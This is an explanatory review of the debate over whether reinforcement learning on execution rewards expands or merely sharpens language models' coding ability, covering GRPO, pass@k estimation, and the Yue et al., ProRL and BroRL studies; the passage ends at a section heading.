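# Does reinforcement learning on execution rewards expand a model's coding ability or only sharpen it?

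## How models are trained on test results, and how pass@k is measured

Large language models write programs one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution they compute, so the same prompt can yield a different program on every attempt. A model acquires most of its knowledge of code in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts programming problems, a computer runs the attempts against tests, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. The score from the tests is called an execution reward. Older forms of RL for language models relied on people's judgements of which answer they preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that tests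 can replace those judgements wherever a computer can check the outcome. This kind of training, which also covers mathematics problems with a checkable answer, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Both sides of the debate accept that this training raises scores. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it only makes a model quicker to reach solutions it could already reach with many attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) summarises other researchers' reply that this holds only in domains where the model was already well trained, and that RL can add a good deal elsewhere. The question was still open in April 2026, when *ScaleBox* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for checking programs, cited work on both sides.

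### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the default choice for RLVR.

A prompt might describe a programming task for which the trainers have ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. The model receives the prompt and writes a group of separate attempts, called rollouts. To train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and used 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 rollouts per step.

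Software then extracts the program from each rollout and runs it. Untested code can loop forever or damage the machine, so trainers confine it to a sandbox. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) ran each program in an isolated process limited to ten seconds and 2 GB of memory. Errors at this stage directly affect the training signal. Liu and Zhang's *Code-R1* (2025), an open-source coding run on 12,000 problems, documents how wrong tests and mismatched execution environments can reward incorrect programs. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the DeepCoder model on about 24,000 problems over two and a half weeks, kept only problems whose official solution passed all of the tests.

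*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) defines the two common versions of the reward. A full-pass reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a per-test reward is the fraction of tests it passes. A program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9 under the per-test reward but 0 under the full-pass reward, the same as a program that crashes on its first line. The full-pass reward is conventional, and DeepCoder's trainers used it. The Decoder reported that for problems with many tests, they ran only the 15 hardest.

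GRPO does not use these rewards directly. It converts each one into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass every test and the reward is full-pass. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing rollout gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. In general, if a share p of the group passes, the advantage of a pass is √((1−p)/p) and the advantage of a failure is −√(p/(1−p)). A pass gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group pass, so a lone pass among 16 gets +3.87.

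GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method from which DeepSeek derived GRPO, instead trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. Removing that network saves a good deal of memory and computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division for that reason, and the drawback of doing so, which is less weight on hard problems with only a few correct rollouts. In the example above, without the division, the lone pass among 16 would have an advantage of 0.94 and a pass in the group with four successes would have 0.75, a ratio of 1.25. With the division, the ratio is about 2.2.

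Under the full-pass reward, if all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no learning signal. (The formula would otherwise divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.) Trainers have several ways to avoid wasting computation on such groups. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* started with four rollouts and sampled more, up to eight, until the rewards differed. DeepCoder's trainers filtered problems by difficulty before training.

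In the last part of the step, the algorithm updates the model's weights to make tokens in rollouts with positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with negative advantage less probable. In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces a superfluous comment in a passing program as much as the line that solved the problem. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out only over many rollouts.

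Two methods keep the update small. Clipping takes the ratio of a rollout's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range around 1. The KL penalty increases as the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave this penalty a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. The model card for Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* lists looser limits, with no KL penalty and a higher upper limit on the clipping range to encourage exploration.

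The updated model then writes the rollouts for the next batch. Liu and Zhang repeated this cycle for 832 steps on their larger dataset, and DeepSeek repeated it for 10,400. In this basic form of training, nobody shows the model a correct program. It learns only from text it wrote itself, so one might suspect that the training cannot give it new abilities.

### Which model the training starts from

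A base model has only been pretrained. Developers can train it further by instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, or by distillation, which uses the outputs of a stronger model. An RL run can begin from any of these checkpoints, and the one it begins from is called the starting model.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Open-source coding runs typically don't start from a base model because, according to Yue and colleagues, RL applied directly to one tends to be unstable for code and has limited effect. Yue and colleagues therefore start their own coding comparisons from an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and a distilled model with 14 billion.

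The labels "Zero" and "base model" can mislead readers about how much training a model had before reinforcement learning. Liu and Zhang named their models "Code-R1-Zero", after DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. Their larger run raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, from 24.0% to 29.7%. Agentica reports a rise from 53.0% to 60.6% on the same benchmark "over the base model", but that model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

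If RL adds no new solutions to a distilled model, distillation may already have supplied the solutions that RL would otherwise have found. The result would therefore not settle what the same training could add to a base model.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k, the measure at the centre of the dispute, comes from code evaluation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit it to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and supply the estimator that is now standard. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model they had trained, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once with 100 attempts at each.

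pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One attempt at the last problem almost always fails, but a hundred attempts succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

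At k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once, which is how Yue and colleagues use it. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle with access to the tests. Coverage therefore differs from practical usefulness, since a programmer with 256 candidate programs and no tests has no such oracle to pick the right one.

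Measuring pass@k takes some care. One could draw k programs per problem and check whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and calculate for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of selections of k programs that contain no correct program. Say a model writes n = 10 programs, of which c = 2 pass, and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

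Chen and colleagues show that plugging the observed success rate into the earlier formula underestimates pass@k on average. In this example, a rate of 2/10 would give 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. The bias arises because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward in p, so an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The combinatorial formula is unbiased, so although any one estimate may be off, the errors average out over repeated evaluations.

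Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. A higher temperature produces more varied programs. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Two pass@k curves are therefore comparable only if the evaluators state how they sampled. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for models before and after RL.

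### Two problems and two curves

RL can raise accuracy while lowering coverage. For example, on a hypothetical two-problem benchmark, a model might initially solve problem A with probability 0.10 per attempt and problem B with probability 0.01. After RL, it might solve A with probability 0.90 but never solve B.

| Attempts (k) | A, before RL | B, before RL | Average before RL | Average after RL |
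|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.508 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

On a single attempt the trained model is about eight times as accurate. Its curve then flattens almost immediately, because it nearly always solves A within a few attempts and never solves B. The starting model's curve climbs slowly and passes the trained model's at k = 18. By k = 256 the starting model solves nearly everything, while the trained model still solves only half. This can't be predicted from average accuracy at k = 1, because a model that solves each problem 45% of the time would also score 0.45, but would solve almost all of them within ten attempts.

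Some published comparisons show curves of this shape, but researchers disagree about what it means when the curves cross. The two problems are nearly enough to explain the terms used in that dispute.

Problem A is a case of sharpening, because the starting model already produced correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts and RL made them more probable. Problem B is a case of shrinkage, because the starting model solved it within 256 attempts and the trained model does not. Expansion is the reverse of shrinkage. Suppose the starting model solves a third problem, C, once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it once in twenty. In 256 attempts, the starting model has about a 1 in 3,900 chance of solving C, while the trained model is almost certain to solve it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same criterion,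 under which RL has moved the boundary of what a model can do if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large sampling budget.

The starting model already had a nonzero probability of solving C. Wu and colleagues observe that a language model ordinarily gives some positive probability to every token, and hence to every finite program that the sampling rules allow. If "could already solve" meant "could solve with any probability above zero", expansion would be impossible by definition, so "expansion" and "sharpening" need to be defined for a stated number of attempts. With a budget of ten million attempts per problem, the starting model would almost certainly have solved C, and the same change would count as sharpening.

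Wu and colleagues measure this by giving the models before and after RL the same number of attempts at each problem, then sorting the problems into four groups: solved by both, gained, lost, and solved by neither. Net change is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by the number that at least one of the models solved. For A and B alone, one problem is solved by both models and one is lost, so net change is −1/2. The separate counts matter because gains and losses can cancel. A model that gains five problems and loses five has the same coverage as before, but it no longer solves the same problems.

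Chance also affects these counts. The starting model has a 0.01 chance of solving B on each attempt, so it will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time. If RL left that chance unchanged, about one evaluation in fourteen would still show B as gained, and equally many would show it as lost. More attempts make such errors rarer, so Wu and colleagues allowed at least 1,024 attempts per problem in their main comparisons on code.

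## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

The main evidence for sharpening comes from an April 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

Yue and colleagues compared coverage before and after RL. If RL only sharpens, the starting model should catch up with the trained model as the number of attempts grows. They report that it did so on code, mathematics and problems that combine text with images. They then tried to find out why, working almost entirely in mathematics.

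### Coding results

The main coding model Yue and colleagues tested was CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, from Liu and Zhang's larger Code-R1 run. That run used problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and TACO, a dataset of programming-contest problems. Yue and colleagues compared the model with its starting model on 279 problems from the fifth release of LiveCodeBench and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises with extra tests to catch wrong programs that the original tests miss. They also compared DeepCoder-14B with the distilled model it started from, but only on LiveCodeBench.

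The RL-trained Code-R1 model does better than its starting model on a single attempt, but Yue and colleagues report that the starting model solves more problems at 128 attempts. At that point the RL model's pass@k curve has levelled off while the starting model's is still rising, so more attempts would probably widen the gap. A user who draws only a few programs per problem is still likely to be better off with the RL model.

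Yue and colleagues describe the coding curves as highly consistent with their mathematics curves, where the starting model catches up with the RL-trained model after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one mathematics comparison, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva benchmark than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

The coding results are few, but they avoid an obvious objection to the mathematical ones. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on AIME might owe something to luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers. On the hardest problems that the starting model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems,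 they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 problems out of 25. With code there is much less to check, because a random guess has almost no chance of passing a set of unit tests. (A program with a subtle bug can still pass if the tests are thin, and 128 attempts give it more chances to do so.)

The prompt used in the coding comparison makes the results harder to interpret. Yue and colleagues had no official evaluation prompt for Code-R1, so they used the standard LiveCodeBench prompt and appended the opening of a Python code block. This pushes both models to start writing the program without first reasoning in prose, and it differs from the prompt Code-R1 saw in training. The effect on accuracy seems small, since they measured a pass@1 of 28.6%, against the 29.7% that Liu and Zhang reported. But those figures don't show whether the prompt lowers the RL model's coverage at 128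 attempts.

### Gains and losses on individual problems

Curves give only totals, so Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. They do this for LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450 with the Code-R1 model, and for the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME with a mathematics model trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Sorting their lists into the four groups from the previous section gives these counts:

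| | LiveCodeBench, about 50 problems | AIME 2024 (mathematics), 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 19 | 19 |
| Only the starting model solves (lost) | 4 | 4 |
| Only the RL model solves (gained) | 1 | 0 |
| Neither model solves | about 26 | 7 |

The starting model solves 23 of the coding problems, and the RL model solves 20. The RL model solves one problem that the starting model doesn't (430) and fails four that the starting model solves (409, 432, 436 and 448). Across the 24 problems solved by at least one of the models, the net change is (1 − 4)/24, or −12.5%.

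The two models differed on only five coding problems. If RL had no effect on coverage and each of the five were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least four would still be losses about 19% of the time. The slice also covers a small part of the benchmark, and its problem numbers run past 279, so it evidently comes from a longer list than the main test set. It adds little to the curves as evidence that RL shrinks coverage in code. It is better evidence that gains are rare, since the starting model could already solve 19 of the 20 problems that the RL model solved.

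The result on problem 430 might be a real gain or a sampling accident of the kind described in the previous section. Finding out would require giving the starting model a few thousand more attempts at that problem.

So the coding data support the claim that RL lets a model solve almost no new problems, but not that it lets a model solve none. Yue and colleagues have made both claims. In early versions of the paper, and in the abstract they submitted for a listing at ICML, another machine-learning conference, they wrote that RL does "not" elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns. The lead author, Yang Yue, also told The Decoder that the training doesn't enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. The fifth version of the paper has "rarely" instead of "not", and in their NeurIPS talk they said that there are "very few" problems only the RL model can solve.

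### A later comparison on OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a family of language models with a fully public training corpus. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) compared how OLMo 2 checkpoints performed on code after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and after RL. It tested three model sizes on HumanEval and MBPP (500 problems), neither of which was in the pretraining data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with eight.

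| Model and benchmark | Supervised, k = 1 | RL, k = 1 | Supervised, k = 8 | RL, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HumanEval | 42.0 | 40.6 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| 13B, HumanEval | 44.8 | 45.3 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| 32B, HumanEval | 53.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
| 7B, MBPP | 28.3 | 27.1 | 32.6 | 30.5 |
| 13B, MBPP | 35.3 | 37.4 | 41.1 | 41.8 |
| 32B, MBPP | 39.8 | 38.1 | 46.1 | 42.0 |

In five of the six rows, the supervised model gains more than the RL model when attempts increase from one to eight. On HumanEval, the 13B and 32B models show the crossing that Yue and colleagues describe, with RL ahead at one attempt and behind at eight. The 7B RL model is instead behind at one attempt and ahead at eight on HumanEval. On MBPP, the 13B RL model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8.

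This is weak support for the sharpening view. Eight attempts are far too few to measure coverage, and the curves can't be extended far enough because Ye and colleagues drew only 11 responses per problem. They also don't say that OLMo 2's RL stage rewarded programs for passing tests. They attribute RL's poor results in code to a reward that captures correctness less directly than in mathematics, which would be an odd description of an execution reward, since that comes from running the program. If the RL stage had little to do with code, the comparison is mostly evidence about how RL on other tasks affects a model's programming. Its curves have a similar shape to those of Yue and colleagues, but it doesn't test their claim about execution rewards.

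### How probable the solutions were before training

Coverage counts leave out how a model solved a problem. RL could replace a clumsy method with a better one on the same problems without changing the counts. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how probable the RL model's responses were under the starting model, but only in mathematics.

Their measure is perplexity. For a response of T tokens,

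perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all tokens in the response. If a model gave every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. If it gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Lower values mean that the model was more likely to write that response itself.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL-trained version. The starting model's perplexity on the RL responses closely matched the lower part of its range on its own responses, which means the RL model was writing what the starting model already tended to write. They conclude that the starting model's distribution already contained all the reasoning paths the RL model uses.

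The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only two problems and perplexity is an average over the whole response. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive token to which the starting model gave a probability of one in a million, and the rest is routine. Its perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if that token had been certain, yet the starting model is a million times less likely to produce the solution. Low perplexity shows that the RL model's tokens are likely under the starting model on average, but it can't rule out a rare and important step.

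Success rates on individual problems are more direct evidence. Yue and colleagues plot the number of problems at each accuracy level for the 7B model on Minerva, before and after RL. After RL, more problems have success rates close to 1 and fewer have rates around 0.1 or 0.2, as expected if RL only sharpens. More problems also have a success rate of exactly zero. The average score thus rises because the model more reliably solves problems that the starting model sometimes solved, and these gains outweigh the losses on some problems it no longer solves.

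Yue and colleagues applied the same reasoning to another group's claim of expansion. That group trained AceReason-Nemotron by RL from a distilled 7B model and reported that it solved four AIME problems on which the distilled model had failed 64 times each. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the distilled model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. If its chance of solving the fourth problem was about 1 in 5,120 per attempt, it had only about a 1% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. Whether the four problems count as expansion or sharpening therefore depends on how many attempts the distilled model gets.

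They defend the larger budget on practical grounds. Random typing would also solve any problem eventually, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and an answer of 200 tokens, the chance per attempt is around 1 in 10^895. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, RL might find the solution over millions of rollouts. They think it almost certainly wouldn't if the chance were 1 in 10 billion.

### Six algorithms, and what further training did

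To test whether another algorithm would expand a model's ability more than GRPO does, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms: GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. They trained on 2,000 competition math problems from the Omni-MATH dataset and held back another 821 for testing. Each step used 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, with no KL penalty.

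To compare the algorithms they define the sampling efficiency gap:

sampling efficiency gap = starting model's pass@256 − RL model's pass@1

An ideal sharpener would solve on its first attempt everything that the starting model can solve within 256 attempts, so its gap would be zero. In the two-problem example from the previous section, the gap is 0.96 − 0.45 = 0.51.

On the 821 test problems, the starting model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the six trained models' pass@1 scores were 41 to 45 points lower, between 23.8% and 28.1%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the gaps were 21 to 23 points. The differences between algorithms are small compared with these gaps. DAPO, which keeps drawing rollouts until it has enough groups with mixed results, had slightly higher pass@1 on the training problems and on MATH500 but needed three to six times as many samples per batch. Yue and colleagues infer that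 current RL is far from optimal even as a method of sharpening.

The same experiment supports their claim that RL shrinks coverage less well. They write that starting models surpass RL models at large k on every benchmark, but across the six algorithms and three sets of problems, the RL model has the higher pass@256 in 10 of 18 comparisons, including all six on MATH500. Its leads are at most 1.2 points and its deficits at most 2.1, so coverage seems to have barely changed while accuracy more than doubled.

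Coverage does fall when training continues. Yue and colleagues followed the GRPO run to 450 steps:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same period, and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or roughly 36 of 821 problems. The model's gain in pass@1 after step 150 was therefore mostly on problems it had trained on.

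The model may instead have narrowed because the training data were small and repetitive. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through a training set of 2,000. A larger and more varied set might not have the same effect. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a limit of RL itself.

Yue and colleagues also varied other training settings, again in mathematics. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved coverage at 128 attempts (pass@128), though the starting model's coverage was still higher. They had the resources for only 220 steps of this, so the longer-term effect is unknown. Adding a KL penalty, which one might expect to protect the starting model's variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

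The third change was to the sampling temperature. RL concentrates a model's token probabilities, so its answers are less varied at the same temperature. The RL model might therefore lose at large k only because the evaluation samples it too narrowly. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature, from 0.6 to 0.9 on one contest benchmark, until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the starting model's. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lost variety explains only part of the narrowing.

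### The contrast with distillation

Distillation provides a way to check whether pass@k can detect new ability at large k. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with two models derived from it. Other researchers had trained one by RL, and DeepSeek had trained the other on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at both small and large k. Pass@k can therefore detect expansion, at least in mathematics, and the RL model didn't show it.

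Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. A stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the model being trained would almost never produce in its own rollouts.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that RL can't create new methods. The teacher in this experiment, DeepSeek-R1, had itself gone through large-scale RL. Its methods may have come from pretraining a much larger model, or RL may have developed some of them. Finding out would require comparing DeepSeek's base model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero at large k. Yue and colleagues said on their project page that they were working on this.

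There is also no matching result for code. The closest is the DeepCoder comparison, but it starts from an already distilled model, so it can't show how RL and distillation would compare from the same base model.

### The limits Yue and colleagues acknowledge

When asked on their project page whether they claim that RL can't take a model's reasoning beyond its base model's, Yue and colleagues answer that they are "not making such a strong claim". They limit their conclusions to RL as open-source developers practised it at the time, and they name several ways the result might change.

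One limitation is that the coding comparisons don't start from base models. In mathematics, the paper could compare base models with versions trained directly by RL, but it found no open-source run of that kind in coding, for the reasons of stability and limited effect given earlier. It argues that an instruction-tuned model is an acceptable substitute because it was tuned mainly on general requests, not on long worked reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of the Code-R1 comparison, but it doesn't cover DeepCoder, whose starting model had trained on long worked reasoning.

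Another limit is that all of this training is single-turn. The model writes one answer and receives a score, but never reads an error message and tries again. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could give a model experience that its pretraining didn't supply, and in their talk they say the same of tools and outside information. They also suspect that token-by-token sampling is a poor way to explore. A response very different from the model's typical output will usually be nonsense and receive no reward, so training rarely has an unusual success to reinforce.

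The most important limitation for this dispute is scale. The two coding comparisons used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. At NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary experiment on Magistral Medium, a much stronger reasoning model trained purely by RL, and said their conclusion held there too. They still said that changes such as larger models, more varied training problems and more computation might let RL go further, and they suggested training on problems at the edge of what a model can do. Researchers who report expansion have relied on several of these changes, especially much longer training.

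## The case that prolonged training finds new solutions

In May 2025, a month after Yue and colleagues released their paper, NVIDIA researchers published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They claimed the opposite, that such training expands a language model's reasoning boundaries. They argued that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon and had worked in specialised domains where the starting model was already well trained, leaving little to discover.

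NVIDIA's post *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* contrasts conventional runs of a few hundred steps in one domain with the company's own run of more than 3,000 steps in five domains. According to the post, short runs have earned RL a reputation as "temperature distillation", meaning that they only make a model more likely to produce the outputs it already favoured. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an outside survey, also describes the position that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, RL can find and reinforce solutions that are new to the model.

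The complaint about training length fits the evidence in the previous section. Yue and colleagues followed their own run for 450 steps, and the larger Code-R1 run lasted 832. The complaint about domains is harder to apply to code, because ProRL's best-known evidence comes from outside coding. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), that evidence comes from two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the starting model did poorly. The puzzles are from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers.

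### The ProRL recipe

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, July 2025), whose contributors include all eight ProRL authors, describes in detail how the same released model was trained. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. ProRL therefore tests what RL adds after distillation, as the DeepCoder comparison did.

The training set contains about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming-contest problems and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. The grader rewards code per test, running every test instead of stopping at the first failure. It gives zero to a program that doesn't compile or takes more than five seconds in total.

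The model writes 16 rollouts per problem at a temperature of 1.2, which is high. The aim is to avoid entropy collapse, in which the model's token probabilities become so concentrated that its attempts at a problem are nearly identical. GRPO then has little to compare. The NVIDIA team found that a high temperature only delays the collapse, so they added four other measures:

- Decoupled clipping sets separate limits on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. The lower limit is the usual 0.2, but the upper one is 0.4. The algorithm can thus push a token with a probability of 1% up to 1.4% before clipping removes the incentive, where a symmetric limit of 0.2 would stop it at 1.2%.
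- Dynamic sampling discards problems on which all the rollouts succeed or all fail.
- The KL penalty stays, with a coefficient a tenth of DeepSeek's.
- Resets replace the reference copy with a recent snapshot of the model and clear the optimizer's state, the running averages it uses to set the size of each update.

The resets allow the training to be prolonged. Without them, the reference stays fixed, and the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from it until the penalty outweighs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, reports that this is how ProRL explains why ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps. A growing penalty can't explain the falling coverage that Yue and colleagues saw between steps 150 and 450, because they trained without a KL penalty.

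The NVIDIA team trained the model in eight consecutive runs, intervening when something went wrong rather than following a fixed schedule. Near the end of the first run, validation scores fell, with a sharp drop on problems from the contest site Codeforces, and a reset restored progress. During the third, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team penalised responses that didn't end properly. They doubled the rollouts to 32 for the sixth and seventh runs. For the eighth, they returned to 16 rollouts and doubled the response limit to 16,000 tokens. The whole process took about 16,000 GPU hours.

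Average single-attempt accuracy rose by 13.9 points on coding benchmarks, 14.7 on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from the model learning to format its answers, because the starting model often used the wrong kind of brackets, even on simple arithmetic, and the checker marked those answers wrong. The team also guided its interventions with validation scores that came partly from benchmarks it later reported, including Codeforces, so the results may be slightly inflated.

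The second version, ProRL v2, keeps most of the recipe. According to NVIDIA, it resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps, lowers the upper clipping limit to 0.28, and applies a penalty for long answers intermittently. It also normalises advantages across the whole batch of problems, without first dividing by each group's standard deviation. NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k climbed over thousands of steps, but it doesn't give the value of k, which matters because the dispute is about large values of k.

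ProRL differs from earlier runs in its length, its mix of tasks and its safeguards against collapse, so the effect of length alone is hard to isolate. Sun and colleagues criticize the evidence for expansion in general on related grounds. They argue that when the training data are large and varied, it is hard to tell how or why RL found a new strategy, so they built controlled coding puzzles.

### Scaling the number of rollouts

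In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (October 2025) reported that ProRL's v2 model had reached a plateau at about 3,000 steps. They continued training it once with the original 16 rollouts per problem and once with 512, on the theory that broader sampling makes each update more reliable. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* adds a longer run with 512 rollouts. The code score is average pass@1 on four sets of contest problems.

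| Rollouts per problem | Steps after 3,000 | Hours on 64 GPUs | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0 | 0 | 52.00 |
| 16 | 225 | 56.3 | 52.26 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 52.74 |
| 512 | 134 | 122.8 | 53.48 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 54.20 |
| 512 | 419 | 393.9 | 56.64 |

For roughly equal time, 512 rollouts raised the code score by 1.48 points and 16 rollouts raised it by 0.74. The advantage is not uniform. On TACO, one of the four problem sets, the two models are almost level at 37.15% and 37.06%. Equal time also didn't mean an equal number of rollouts: the 512-rollout run generated about 14 million and the other about 10 million, because large groups use the hardware more efficiently. (Either figure is far beyond the roughly 460,000 rollouts in the longest run by Yue and colleagues.)

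The plateau is also less clear in code than in the other domains. With 16 rollouts, the mathematics and puzzle scores rose a little and then slipped back, while the code score kept rising. It gained 0.57 points between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.74 points over the next 535 steps, so if anything, its improvement sped up. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues doubled the maximum response length when they resumed training.

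They also compared the two final models on more than 10,000 individual problems from all domains and found an average difference of 0.33 percentage points, with a p-value below one in a million. The difference between these two models is therefore very unlikely to come from the choice of problems, but the test doesn't show how much the outcome would vary if they repeated the training.

The longest run gives the most impressive result for code, scoring 4.64 points above a model that had supposedly stopped improving. It used about 25,000 GPU hours, and there is no 16-rollout run of the same length to compare it with. NVIDIA concludes that such plateaus result from too little exploration rather than fundamental limits of RL. That seems right for single-attempt accuracy, at least for this model. But BroRL measures only that, and a model could gain all 4.64 points through sharpening, by becoming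 more reliable on problems it already solved once in ten attempts.

### Counting gains and losses over thousands of attempts

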